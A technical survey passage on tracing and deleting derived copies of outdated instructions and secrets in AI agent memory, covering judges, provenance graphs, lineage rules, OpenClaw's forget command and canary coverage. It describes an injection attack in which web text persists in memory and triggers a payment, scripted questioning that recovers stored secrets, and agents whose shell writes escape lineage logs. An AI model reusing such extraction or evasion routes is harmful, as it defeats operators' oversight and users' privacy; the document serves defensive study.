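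Judges also miss things that people notice. *FACTWASH* (2026), a study of memory software that turns hearsay into plain fact, used a judge to decide whether each stored memory would mislead a later reader. Among memories written by real extraction software, nearly all those the judge flagged were misleading, but it missed 14 of the 20 that a human labeller had flagged. Replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge reduced this gap but did not eliminate it. The judge often justified a miss by saying that the memory preserved the core fact, which is also true of r. The paper tested only one set of instructions for the judge. On deliberately evasive wording, the judge found nearly twice as many cases as the paper's own detector.

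The choice of model makes a large difference. When Yang had three models decide whether 100 test cases were well formed, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the majority of ten human annotators on 99, Qwen-2.5-72B on 79 and DeepSeek-V3 on 58. In a separate check of handwritten cases, Qwen wrongly rejected 16, and 11 of those errors came from comparing identifiers letter by letter, which people use a model to avoid. Figures for weaker judges therefore probably understate what a current model can do.

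With about a thousand short memories, an operator can have a strong model read all of them, and what it finds will depend mostly on the question it is given. If asked "Does this repeat the $500 limit?", the model would probably flag f and l. If asked "Could an agent that read this approve a $320 refund alone?", it should also flag r, p and c, though none of these studies measured how reliably a model answers that kind of question.

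### Content that no single text states

So far each leftover has been a single text that a good enough reader could recognise. Saleh and colleagues also tested memories that contained no such text, in the experiment with a secret stored in pieces. Each secret consisted of a region, a mnemonic and a number. In the baseline condition (C0), the memory held the whole string. In C1, it held only the three labelled parts, with the public rule for joining them. C2 started from C1, but the software then removed everything that the lineage records traced to the secret. C3 kept the region and the mnemonic but left out the number. The experiment tested each of three models on 104 pairs of agents built from familiar templates and 104 pairs built from new ones. One agent in each pair had never received the secret.

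| Model | Templates | Whole secret stored (C0) | Three parts stored (C1) | Replies naming region / mnemonic when the number is missing (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | familiar | 54% | 82% | 93 / 93 of 104 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | new | 59% | 62% | 69 / 69 of 104 |
| Mistral-7B | familiar | 100% | 99% | 104 / 104 of 104 |
| Mistral-7B | new | 72% | 86% | 101 / 101 of 104 |
| Phi-3-medium | familiar | 96% | 92% | 102 / 96 of 104 |
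| Phi-3-medium | new | 97% | 92% | 93 / 93 of 104 |

The percentages show how often one question recovered the exact secret. A string search over the 1,248 memory states with altered storage would not have found the full secret in any of them, but in three of the six rows the agent recovered it more often from the parts than from the whole. Agents that had never received the secret did not recover any of it, and neither did any agent under C2. Leaving out the number also stopped full recovery, but most replies still revealed the other two parts, so a test that counts only complete secrets would have found no leak under C3.

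The result depends on the agent having every part and the rule. In the benchmark's original test, separate records also carried the parts of a secret but without this arrangement, and eight questioning strategies recovered none of 50 secrets on either set of templates. Still, something similar could easily happen in the shop. If one note sets the refund limit at twice the voucher limit and another sets the voucher limit at $250, the agent can work out the $500 refund limit even though neither note contains that figure.

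In an example from Ohrimenko, a user tells gpt-4.1-nano "I live in Paris", the model acknowledges it, and the conversation continues for six more messages. If the user later asks to delete that fact, a search by wording or by meaning finds the first two messages, but a reader can still work out the city from messages 4 and 8, both replies from the model. The same thing happened on Gemini after a user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris. An embedding search doesn't help much, because a reply can depend on a fact without resembling it. A suggestion to visit a particular museum, for instance, isn't a paraphrase of "I live in Paris". In the shop, approval c likewise depends on the old limit without resembling it.

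Letting old messages drop out of the context doesn't solve the problem either. In a second conversation, the model received only the five latest messages each time. Message 8 still revealed the location, although the first message was out of range by then. Message 4 was still in range, which the model had written with the first message in its context.

### Ghost Echoes

Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, argue that a deleted record can leave a trace even when none of its text survives. They filled a vector database, which retrieves records by embedding similarity, with 500 invented records about people and their health. For each of 18 target records they found a query that returned the target first. They noted the top five results, deleted the target and ran the query again. Three random seeds made 54 trials. They measured drift as the distance between the average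 embedding of the five results before and after:

Δ = ‖μ_before − μ_after‖.

Deleting the target, a record in the top five results, caused a median drift of 0.152, compared with 0.041 for deleting a record from the same cluster that was not in the top five. Deleting the target caused the larger drift in 53 of the 54 trials. It also changed the vocabulary of the five results more, with a Jaccard distance of 0.285 compared with 0.095. Using five queries, an attacker could detect the deletion 61.1% of the time, even though no deleted record came back in 270 trials across five databases.

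These figures are weak evidence that anything survives. Under the paper's own definition, the database should be compared with one that never held the record, but the experiment compares the same database before and after the deletion. When the top result is deleted, another record takes its place in the top five, so the average moves even if the deletion is perfect. With embeddings of length one, replacing one of the five results moves the average by a fifth of the distance between the old record and the new one. A replacement with a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to the deleted record is enough to produce a drift of 0.152. Deleting a record from outside the top five leaves those results unchanged, so the control was bound to show less drift.

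Mukkuzhi and colleagues also rebuilt the whole index without the deleted records and got exactly the same drift. They conclude that rebuilding fails to erase the trace. A simpler explanation is that the drift measures the record's absence, since a fresh index has never contained it. This doesn't fit all the data, because an exact search would show no drift in the control, so part of the 0.041 may come from the approximate index these databases use. Someone who saw the results before and after the deletion may well notice that a record has gone. That is a privacy concern for a patient, but it wouldn't keep an old refund limit in force.

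### Where text search is useful

Verbatim copies are common enough that a string search for the old wording is worth running first. It takes almost no effort and finds copies even if nobody recorded where they came from. The operator can also search for the subject. A search for "refund" should match all six artifacts in the example, though it would miss a note that says "money back". It would also match every ordinary conversation about refunds, but a person or a model can then read the results.

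String matching can also stop an exact copy from coming back. The filter that Saleh and colleagues tested uses a keyed fingerprint of the exact attribute and value, such as "door code" and the code itself, so it doesn't need to store the secret. Without the filter, a scripted set of questions recovered the secret from Qwen2.5-7B in 73.5% of cases on familiar templates, and each time the secret was written back into memory. With the filter on, no write succeeded, but the questions recovered the secret just as often, and the agent gave it in 68% of fresh sessions, because it could still read the old summary.

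The filter blocks only exact matches, so text with different capitals, spacing or wording gets through. In a small test, it let through all 20 harmless near misses, including values that differed by one character. This is useful when a value is revised, because a fingerprint of "refund limit: $500" would not block "refund limit: $100", whereas a similarity filter probably would. But the fingerprint would also miss "refund limit: 500 dollars", and it would block an accurate history entry in the original form. The operator would have to word that entry differently, for example as "$500 until 31 May".

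## Provenance graphs and what they must record

An operator can use a lineage graph to find the artifacts that a search for "$500" misses (the summary r, the playbook entry p and the approval c) by following the arrows from s. But the memory software must record those arrows when it writes each artifact, and someone has to decide what counts as a parent. If the software records too few parents, the check will miss old copies, and if it records too many, a change to one directive will cast doubt on almost everything the agent has written.

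### Dependency records before agents

Reasoning programs already kept provenance records in the 1970s. In the truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle described in 1979, each belief has one or more justifications, which list the beliefs it rests on. When a justification fails, the program finds the beliefs that relied on it and retracts those with no other support.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply this method to agent memory and give the arrows types, because an artifact that rests on outdated information isn't always wrong. Under their scheme, replacing s would mark f as needing verification, since s supports it. It would mark c as useful only for history, since c records a decision that used f. The agent could still cite c in an answer about April. The researchers supplied the arrows themselves in 100 invented cases and left inferring them from memory text to future work.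 Wrong answers fell from 11 to 3 out of 300 when the arrows were followed beyond the changed record, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Database researchers distinguish two kinds of provenance for a query's output. Where-provenance is the place in the source data that a value came from, and why-provenance is all the source data that influenced whether the output appears. For example, the $320 figure in approval c came from the customer's request, but the approval exists because of s. A text search can at best find where-provenance, but an operator needs why-provenance to find c.

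A list of influences still doesn't show how they combine. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, record this as a polynomial with one variable for each source row. Multiplication means that the query used rows together, and addition means that it had alternative ways to reach the same output. In their example, a query over a small table gives two output rows the polynomials

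2x² + xy and 2y² + xy.

The polynomial 2x² + xy describes three derivations, two that use row x twice and one that combines x with y. Setting y to 0 shows whether an output survives the loss of row y. Here the polynomial becomes 2x², which isn't zero, so the output stays. Another output, with the polynomial 2y² + xy, must be deleted because its polynomial becomes 0. Why-provenance is the set {x, y} for both outputs, so it doesn't distinguish them. In a workshop talk the same year, Green and colleagues listed "deletion propagation" among their reasons for studying provenance.

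Suppose the shop's memory software had merged s and the shift manager's April message, m, into one fact about the $500 limit. If either source alone was enough to produce the fact, its polynomial is s + m. Setting s to 0 leaves m, so the fact survives. That is correct for a database, but the operator wants the $500 limit gone and has to set both s and m to 0.

Polynomials like these are possible because a database query has known steps. A language model reads its whole prompt at once, and nothing in the output shows whether two messages were alternatives or whether the model needed both. The cautious assumption is that every artifact is a single product of everything in the prompt, so losing any one source invalidates the artifact. Some such caution is unavoidable even for databases. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) calls a record dependency-correct if it links each part of an output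 to every part of the input it depends on, and shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a record is as small as possible.

### The messages behind a reply

Ohrimenko makes the same cautious assumption about conversations, counting every message in the prompt as a parent of the reply. Her dependence set Dep(m) is the closure of m in the resulting graph.

The set has to include indirect descendants because later messages can still contain information from a message that has left the window. In the Paris conversation with a window of five messages, message 1 was outside the window for message 8, but message 8 still revealed the user's location through message 4. Ohrimenko lists messages 2, 4 and 8 as dependent on message 1. By her definition, message 6 also depends on it, since its window covered messages 1 to 5.

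If the context window always includes the latest reply, every later reply is in the dependence set, because each has the previous one in its prompt. A running summary has the same effect. Both are common in chat software, so applying the definition to an ordinary chatbot would often mean deleting every reply after the unwanted message.

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, avoids these chains by building each prompt from scratch. It stores all messages outside the model and opens a new session for every question. It then supplies the stored messages most similar to the question, up to five, provided their cosine similarity is above 0.25. In her illustration of the Paris conversation, the model writes message 6 from message 5 alone, so message 6 survives when the user deletes message 1. The graph is also small, with about five identifiers per reply.

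A model given so little context could miss something it needs. On questions about 100 long conversations, DeLLM answered 79% correctly with gpt-4.1-nano, against 84% when the same model read the whole conversation. With gpt-5-nano, the figures were 69% and 76%. But on 440 facts about invented authors, DeLLM did better than the same models with full memory, scoring 89% against 68% for gpt-4.1-nano and 84% against 82% for gpt-5-nano, probably because irrelevant facts distract these small models.

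To test deletion, Ohrimenko invented 100 people, each with ten personal facts, and asked the systems to forget one fact per person. With either model, DeLLM then correctly answered 2.5% of questions about the deleted facts, close to the 1–2% that a model with no memory gets by guessing. A model with ordinary memory that was only asked to forget still answered at least 96% correctly. DeLLM's accuracy on the other facts stayed at 100%.

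She also compared the graph with deletion by similarity for 20 of the people. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required lowering the similarity threshold to 0.1, which reduced accuracy from 100% to 25.8% on the facts that should have been kept. At a threshold of 0.2, the system still answered 9% of questions about deleted facts and 86% of the others. The comparison slightly favours the graph because the similarity system put all past messages in every prompt, giving its replies more chances to pick up the unwanted fact.

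DeLLM can't link one user message to another. If a user says "I live in Paris" and later "I usually run next to river Seine", both messages reveal the city, but neither has a recorded parent. DeLLM also can't reconstruct lineage that wasn't recorded at the time. The 100 long conversations came from an existing dataset with no record of who had read what, so Ohrimenko could test only deletion by similarity on them. Similarly, if an operator's agent has been running without a graph, starting one will cover only what the agent writes from then on.

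### The sound rule and the attributed rule

Ameur and colleagues study the same choice for memory software that writes summaries and facts. The sound rule counts everything in the writer's context as a parent, including every memory the search returned. The attributed rule counts only the items that some method identifies as contributors. In their experiments, these were the three items whose embeddings were closest to the new artifact's.

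The argument for the sound rule depends on the context-confinement lemma. Under this lemma, artifacts outside the closure of s are independent of the content of s, provided the sources are independent of one another. Ameur and colleagues treat the writer as a function W(ctx, θ, ω) of its context, its weights θ and the randomness ω it uses to choose words.

The proof is by induction on the artifacts outside the closure, in order of creation. If an artifact is a source, it is independent of s by assumption. If it is a derived artifact d, none of its parents is in the closure, because otherwise d would be too. By the sound rule, those parents are the whole context from which the model wrote d. They are all older than d, so by induction none of them depends on s. The model computed d from them, θ and ω, so d doesn't depend on s either.

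The attributed rule fails at the step that assumes the parents are the whole context. If s was in the prompt but the method didn't select it, d can contain a detail from s and still lie outside the recorded closure.

All three of the lemma's limitations could apply to the shop. If the model's provider had trained on the shop's conversations, θ might already contain the $500 limit. The shop also couldn't change an email that had told a customer about the limit.

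The remaining limit is that other sources may carry the same information, which is likely when an agent is in use. A customer might write, "You told me small refunds don't need approval." Her message comes from outside, so the graph records it as a source with no parents, even though its content came from s through something the agent said. The experiments couldn't produce this case because they replayed finished conversations between two people who never heard from the agent.

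The proof also treats each list of parents as fixed. In practice, a search chooses which memories go into a prompt, and s and its descendants compete with other memories for places. The content of s may therefore slightly affect which memories the model was given when it wrote d, even when neither s nor any of its descendants was among them. This effect can't transmit the wording of s, so it hardly matters for a refund limit, but it means the sound rule doesn't quite guarantee full independence.

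### The fan-in law

The sound rule is expensive because an artifact stays outside the closure only if every source behind it stays valid. Suppose an artifact has a fan-in of f sources and the operator forgets each source with probability p, independently of the rest. The artifact then survives with probability

(1 − p)^f.

With f = 4 and p = 1%, the chance of survival is 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961, so about 4% of such memories are lost. With f = 69, it falls to about 50%.

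In the largest experiment by Ameur and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B wrote memories from ten long conversations, one session at a time. Its prompt also contained the three most similar earlier memories, whose sources count toward the new memory's fan-in. The mean fan-in was 181.5. For that mean, the formula predicts a loss of 84% when the operator forgets 1% of the turns. The researchers instead applied the formula to each memory's own fan-in and averaged the results, which gives 77.2%, because memories with few sources survive more often than the mean suggests. The measured loss was 73.0%. The remaining gap may well be chance, because the measurement averages only three random selections of turns, and many memories share the same early sources and so tend to survive or disappear together.

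Most of this loss comes from feeding old memories back to the writer. In the earlier run with a 1.5-billion-parameter writer, forgetting 1% of turns removed 74.8% of the memories. The researchers recalculated the loss as if the writer had seen the original turns of the retrieved sessions instead of their summaries, and it was still 59.7%. If each memory had depended only on its own session, the loss would have been 18.9%.

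Chat software with default settings does no better. When Ameur and colleagues added the sound rule to mem0, which shows its writer the last ten messages, forgetting two of six messages left 1 of 11 memories. In a run with 60 messages, 3 of 130 remained.

### What the attributed rule misses

The same experiments measured how much forgotten data could still be recovered under each rule. Ameur and colleagues applied the rules in their system LinEra, which encrypts memories so that forgetting a source also makes its recorded descendants unreadable. They then gave an attacker every file and the current keys. In the Qwen2.5-7B run, 13 of 71 planted secrets leaked under the attributed rule and none under the sound rule. In the earlier run, 3 of 35 leaked under the attributed rule, which erased 56 items, and none leaked under the sound rule, which erased 526.

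The sound rule's zero was expected, because each planted string was unique and the rule erases everything written with that string in view. The result mainly confirms that the software works. In all 13 leaks, the attacker learned only the topic, for instance that someone had a new door code, because the model had folded the message into a summary and the attribution method had missed the link. An agent can act on an equally vague trace of a directive, such as r, so the 13 of 71 is the figure that should concern an operator. However, it comes from a very simple attribution method, and a better one might miss less.

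### Smaller writing windows

A memory writer that is given less text at a time produces memories with fewer parents. Ameur and colleagues tried windows of 2 to 16 turns, with no earlier memories in the prompt. The answer score in the table, taken before the operator has forgotten anything, measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

| Writer | Mean fan-in | Predicted loss at 1% | Measured loss at 1% | Measured loss at 10% | Answer score |
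|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2 turns | 2.0 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 18.6% | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4 turns | 3.8 | 3.7% | 3.9% | 33.0% | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 8 turns | 7.0 | 6.8% | 7.0% | 51.7% | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 16 turns | 11.7 | 11.0% | 12.0% | 66.8% | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, whole session | 126.2 | 67.3% | 64.4% | 100.0% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 turns | 3.8 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 32.7% | 31.8 |
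| Qwen2.5-7B, whole session | 181.5 | 77.2% | 73.0% | 99.6% | 27.8 |

The formula fits well for small windows, which also lose fewer memories and so keep the agent more useful. For Qwen2.5-7B, forgetting 1% of turns under the sound rule cut the answer score from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole sessions, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn windows. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving turns restored both scores.

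Small windows also gave better answers to begin with, but that advantage may not last. The researchers suggest that a small model loses less detail when it summarises a short excerpt. The lead of four-turn windows over whole sessions shrank from 11.2 points with the smaller model to 4.0 with the larger, though the smaller model was scored on 60 questions and the larger on 1,323. A current model could well write better memories from a whole session than from fragments.

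Four-turn windows also needed more model calls, 214 instead of 38 on two conversations. The writer copied secrets word for word more often, 68 of 71 times with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 60 for whole sessions. That makes old text easier to find by search, but leaves more of it behind if the lineage record fails. A writer that sees only four turns and no earlier memories also can't detect that today's refund limit replaces one from March, or learn a procedure from dozens of tickets. The shop's habit of offering refunds early is an artifact with inherently high fan-in, meaning that it derives from many sources.

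The attributed rule also leaked none of the 71 secrets with four-turn windows. This is weak evidence about attribution, because the rule picks three parents and the prompt held only about four messages, so the two rules record nearly the same parents.

### Choosing between the rules

Computer security has a parallel problem. Information-flow control attaches labels such as "secret" to data and blocks actions that the labels forbid, so the software has to decide which labels a language model's output should inherit. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the only safe assumption at present is that it inherits all of them, and soon every piece of data carries every label. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the layout of agent systems and found that system size and the distribution of tools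 strongly affect how fast labels spread. But no layout fully prevented the loss of usefulness, and they conclude that systems also need a way to remove labels. Small writing windows, which are also a layout choice, slow the growth of closures, but the table shows that a third of memories are still lost when the operator forgets a tenth of the turns.

The attributed rule removes labels by guessing which inputs mattered. *Sightline* (2026) explains that this is hard because a model attends to every input at least a little, and an input can decide the output even if the model barely attends to it or removing it changes nothing. A method that drops inputs is therefore reliable only if it comes with an estimate of how often it drops one that mattered. For the attributed rule, the closest figure to such an estimate is the 13 of 71, which applies to one model, one kind of planted text and one way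 of writing memories.

With access to a model's internals, software can measure the influence of each input more directly. *GIF* (2026) calculates how strongly small changes in an input would change the output, and includes a proof linking this score to the actual flow of information. In one example, it gives a private address in the prompt a score of exactly zero, while an attention-based method assigns it 9%. An operator could drop such an input from the list of parents with some confidence. However, the method needs the model's weights, so users of most commercial models can't use it. A score based on small changes also may not predict the effect of removing a whole directive.

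Another option needs no access to the weights. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a method that picks out the messages that influenced a response, then has the model regenerate the response from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful as the original. A poor selection could make the response worse, but the lineage would still be correct because the model used only the selected messages to write the final text. The sound rule then holds with a short list of parents, apart from a slight dependence introduced by how the software chose them. The method adds work every time the agent writes a memory.

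Ameur and colleagues conclude that an operator who uses the attributed rule should not claim to have erased derived data. That seems right, but their conclusion concerns what the operator deletes, and the software can record more than the operator later acts on. A sound record is easy to keep, since the software already has the list of what it put in the prompt and only has to save about 25 identifiers per memory. Anyone can narrow a sound record later with a better attribution method, but nobody can recover parents that the software never saved.

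The record also needs details beyond names. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, lists what makes a memory accountable: its sources, the context in which the agent retrieved it, the period for which it is valid, any conflicts with other memories, and what it later influenced. In the shop, an arrow that points to "the refund directive" must also identify the version. Otherwise, after 1 June, artifacts from the old text and the new would look alike.

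To remove a secret, it is reasonable to delete everything in a sound closure, since losing some harmless memories is less serious than leaking the secret. When a directive is revised, it is better to have a person or a strong model review the closure and withdraw only the memories that mislead. In the run with 967 memories, a turn had 58 descendants on average and 234 at most, which is few enough to review.

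A directive can have far more descendants than a remark in a conversation. If s was part of the agent's standing instructions, it was in the prompt for every reply from 2 March to 31 May, including replies about delivery times and lost passwords. Under the sound rule, all of those replies descend from s, and so does every memory the software wrote from them. The operator then learns little more from the graph than from the date on each artifact. DeLLM's remedy for messages should also work for directives. If the software adds the refund directive to the prompt only when a customer asks about a refund, the closure of s shrinks to roughly the conversations in which s could have mattered.

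## Lineage tools and the copies they do not see

A lineage tool can record only what passes through the point where it hooks into the agent. Most tools hook into the memory software, and some into the model call or the operating system. For example, an old refund limit that reaches the agent by another route never appears in the tool's lineage graph. An operator therefore needs to know where a tool hooks in before relying on its report.

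### Forgetting a session in OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, stores memory as text files with a database index. A scheduled background process called dreaming selects observations from past sessions, and a model merges them into a long-term file, MEMORY.md. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026), which the project accepted on 25 August, OpenClaw previously could not trace a memory to the sessions it came from after one round of dreaming.

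The plan adds a table of origins. When the software forms a memory from a session, it stores the memory's key with the session's ID. During dreaming, the model reports whether each resulting entry is new, merged or a replacement, and which earlier entries went into it. Ordinary code then updates the table, so the model never handles the session IDs and can't garble them. A merged entry e with parents p₁ to pₖ gets the union of their origins:

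O(e) = O(p₁) ∪ … ∪ O(pₖ).

The command `memory forget` removes every entry derived from the chosen session, even if other sessions also support it. OpenClaw doesn't use a model to remove only that session's contribution from merged text. The operator can run dreaming again to rebuild what the other sessions support, though OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* doesn't guarantee that this will work. The command also stores a tombstone for the session. Dreaming, imports of old conversations and even forced index rebuilds check for tombstones, so none of them should bring the session back.

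Suppose the shop's operator had given the directive s in a chat on 2 March. Forgetting that chat would remove the fact f and the entire weekly summary r, including its unrelated content. It would also remove the playbook entry p if dreaming had written p from r. But the command works on sessions, so it can't select s if s is in an instruction file. OpenClaw built the feature for departing employees and erasure requests, and it suits those better than a changed rule.

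The table can also record too few origins. The dreaming model reads all of MEMORY.md and all the new candidates together, but an entry's parents are only the ones listed in the model's reply. This is an attributed rule in which the model does the attribution. Lineage is also lost between sessions, because neither of the plan's tables links a session to the memories that the agent read during it. Suppose the agent reads f in April and tells a customer that $320 needs no approval. According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, the software never extracts a new memory from text that memory itself put into the context. But the agent's reply is new text, and a memory extracted from it would have only the April session as its origin. Forgetting the chat of 2 March would therefore leave that memory in place.

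When text has no recorded origin, the command deletes any line of a memory file or dream diary that contains an exact excerpt from the forgotten session, but it leaves paraphrases in place. If the agent edited a file directly during the session, the command lists that file for a person to review.

All this has shipped. The release notes for the version that introduced the command, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, also list several fixes for forgotten content that survived or came back, for instance in the history of past consolidations. The plan calls for a live test with a real model but gives no results, and it postpones legal holds, which would block some deletions. Upgrading doesn't add origins to memories that older versions staged, so an operator who upgraded in August can't trace a memory from March this way.

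### Signed graphs and watermarks

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, record parents for a different purpose. They want to stop an attacker whose text reaches an agent through a web page, survives in a summary and later causes a payment. Every memory carries its writer's digital signature, a list of parents and a weight w between 0 and 1 for each parent's influence. Trust labels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a memory c takes the worst label among the parents whose weight is above a threshold τ:

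trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }.

An operator could pass on a label such as "derived from the March directive" in the same way.

In a long chain the label can get lost. In one schedule that Ouyang and Hou tested, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 0.7 times the weight of the one before, so the fifth has 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 keeps the label through four links and drops it at the fifth. If no parent is above the threshold, the software treats the memory as trusted. For a revised directive, that default would treat a memory as unaffected because evidence was missing. The main tests avoided this problem by giving every retrieved memory a weight of 1. But by default the software counts only the results of the latest search as parents. If an agent searches twice and then writes, the first results may still be in its context but missing from the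 graph.

When someone deletes a memory, the software adds a signed tombstone to an append-only log. The log keeps a hash of the deleted entry's ID and signature, so nobody can remove an entry unnoticed, but it does not keep the entry's text.

Signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of scripted attack, and the full system stopped all three. In a test with a live model, gpt-5.3-codex, the agent made the forbidden call in 5 of 20 trials without the defence and in none of 20 with it, though the 95% interval for the rate with the defence extends to 16%.

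Signatures and parent lists don't help if someone has rewritten a whole store, metadata included. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) puts evidence of authorship into the choices the memory software makes. At each step the model proposes four acceptable answers, which may differ in the item to update, the item to link or the wording, and gives each a weight. A secret key then determines which one is used, in a way that keeps the choices in proportion to the weights over many updates. Anyone with the key can later replay the selections and check that they match.

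The researchers tested this on two memory systems with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-flash and GLM-5. The right key recovered the full 40-bit identifier from the final store alone, while a wrong key recovered 15% of the bits and signed metadata without a watermark recovered none. Scores on questions about the stored conversations hardly changed. The heaviest content edits to one of the systems cut recovery to 47% on average, and in one case with Qwen the right key did no better than a wrong one. The check also needs data that the software stores beside each memory, so it presumably fails if someone removes that data.

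A watermark can show which agent wrote a store. This would help if an unfamiliar copy of the shop's memory turned up on another team's server, but it wouldn't show which memories came from s.

### General standards and Meta's system

PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes provenance in terms of entities (such as files), the activities that use and produce them, and the agents responsible. An entity can be any size, from a single sentence to a database. *From Agent Traces to Trust* finds that PROV's relations for use, generation and derivation fit AI agents unchanged. But PROV can't directly express that one item supports or contradicts another, because that depends on comparing their content. A PROV record could therefore show that f came from s, but not that f conflicts with the June directive.

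*PROV-AGENT* (2025) applies the standard to individual calls, using a marker in each tool's code and a wrapper around the model. OpenLineage, an open standard for data pipelines, is coarser. It records jobs, their runs and the datasets they read and write, and optionally the columns. An agent's whole memory would probably be one dataset, so the record would not separate r from the other summaries.

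In the most detailed published account of lineage in a large company, Meta (2025) explains that lineage requires an inventory first, and that listing and labelling its millions of data assets took several years. To find flows between them, the company analyses code and logged database queries, and compares sampled values entering and leaving its web systems. In its example, a user's religion that reappears unchanged in a log is a high-confidence match. If the software logs only the number of religions the user entered, the values don't match, but reviewers still receive the pair because the output may be a transformed version of the input. The refund limit would be handled the same way, with f as a match and r as one of many low-confidence pairs.

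Meta first asked each system's owners to report lineage, and progress was slow. It then built lineage logging into shared code libraries, which worked much better. For generative AI, Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes logging at the boundary of each model call, including the model version, inputs and responses. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) puts the resulting graph at billions of connections. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) adds that people can't keep up with classifying new kinds of derived data, such as embeddings, so language models now do part of that work.

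### Routes around the graph

An agent with a shell can leave both the list of artifacts and the lineage graph incomplete. It can read the old limit in an exported report and write a note about it to a new file, and the memory software may log neither the read nor the write. OpenClaw acknowledges that it doesn't fully track shell writes or edits by outside programs. Even a session the operator has excluded from memory can edit MEMORY.md if its tools allow it.

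People also make copies. If a supervisor pastes r into a training document and the agent later reads it, the graph will show the document as a source with no parents. Logs may also go to an outside monitoring service, where the agent can read them if it has a tool for querying that service.

Logs aren't a full record of what an agent has read, either. OpenClaw's *Provenance* notes that full queues and sampling can lose exported records. The project also warns that "absence of a row proves nothing" in its audit ledger, which leaves out prompts, message bodies and filenames, and can be queried only for the past 30 days.

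Other agents have their own stores, and OpenClaw's command has to run separately for each agent, even when they share a workspace. The set of stores an agent can read may also change without anyone editing a setting. According to OpenClaw's later release notes, *v2026.9.2*, agents with session tools can now read and search other agents' conversations unless the operator restricts them. Upgrading could therefore leave a previously complete inventory incomplete.

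Some instructions aren't stored in memory. Ding and colleagues count task lists, permissions and triggers as part of an agent's lasting state. OpenClaw, for instance, has standing intents, which tell the agent to do something when a matching message arrives. They are kept in a separate database table, which isn't listed among the stores that OpenClaw's forget command cleans. A standing intent to offer a refund whenever a customer mentions breakage could therefore keep the unwanted habit going, though by default the intent would stop after three uses or 90 days.

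### Building an inventory

The inventory of copies can start with the configuration. OpenClaw groups its files by how they reach the model. Instruction files, MEMORY.md and a file about the user load at the start of every session. Daily notes and transcripts are available through search, and standing intents appear when triggered. A review file, DREAMS.md, never loads automatically. It still belongs in the inventory because it keeps a record of the text that dreaming has replaced, and an agent with a file tool may be able to open it. Defaults can change, so the operator should list the settings in effect and check them again after each upgrade.

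The next group of tools traces what entered each prompt. Everything a model reads, including the output of shell commands, passes through a model call. A complete log of those calls therefore satisfies the sound rule however the text arrived, provided the software links each new artifact to the call that produced it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, keeps a manifest of what went into the context, separate from its record of actions and their effects. It also has a completeness check that lists any missing evidence.

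Prompt traces show only what the agent has read so far, so they may omit a procedure it needs only twice a year. They also contain another copy of every old instruction, so the operator has to store them where the agent can't read them.

If the agent read some text through a shell, the trace may not show which file it came from, but file-access records can. *Agent libOS* cites CamFlow and LPM, which record provenance for a whole machine from inside the operating system's kernel, and AgentSight, which matches model traffic with effects recorded at the kernel level. A kernel record can show that a program opened the exported report, and the prompt trace can show whether the report's text reached the model. None of these tools covers a service that runs on someone else's machine. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes a lighter option, adapters that monitor file systems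 and databases without changing the application's code.

The operator can then compare the lists. Any file or service that appears in the traces or access records but not in the configuration list is missing from the inventory. If the lists agree, that is weaker evidence that the inventory is complete, because all of them may omit the same store.

### What a canary count can support

Canaries give the operator a way to put a number on coverage, meaning the share of copies that the search finds. If coverage is q and the search finds or misses each canary independently, it finds all n canaries with probability qⁿ. When it does find them all, the operator can say with 95% confidence that

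q ≥ 0.05^(1/n).

If the search misses m canaries, the lower bound is the value of q that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵐ C(n, i)(1 − q)ⁱqⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

| Canaries planted | Canaries found | Coverage with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | at least 74% |
| 20 | 20 | at least 86% |
| 20 | 19 | at least 78% |
| 20 | 18 | at least 72% |
| 59 | 59 | at least 95% |
| 299 | 299 | at least 99% |

Even high coverage leaves a good chance of missing at least one artifact. With 95% coverage, the chance of finding all six artifacts in the shop is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. In the run by Ameur and colleagues, an average turn had 58 descendants, and the chance of finding all of them falls to about 5%. To be 95% sure of finding all 58, the operator would need coverage of about 99.9%. Demonstrating that level of coverage would take roughly 3,400 canaries with no misses.

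These figures also assume that the canaries are spread like real copies. Canaries placed directly in listed stores test only the search, because nobody can plant a string in a store that nobody knows about. To test the inventory, the operator should put canaries in sources, such as a test directive or a customer message, and let the agent run for a few weeks. Someone else should then look for them without using the inventory, for example by searching whole disks and the monitoring service and asking the owners of other agents to search theirs. If a canary turns up in an unlisted place, the inventory has a gap.

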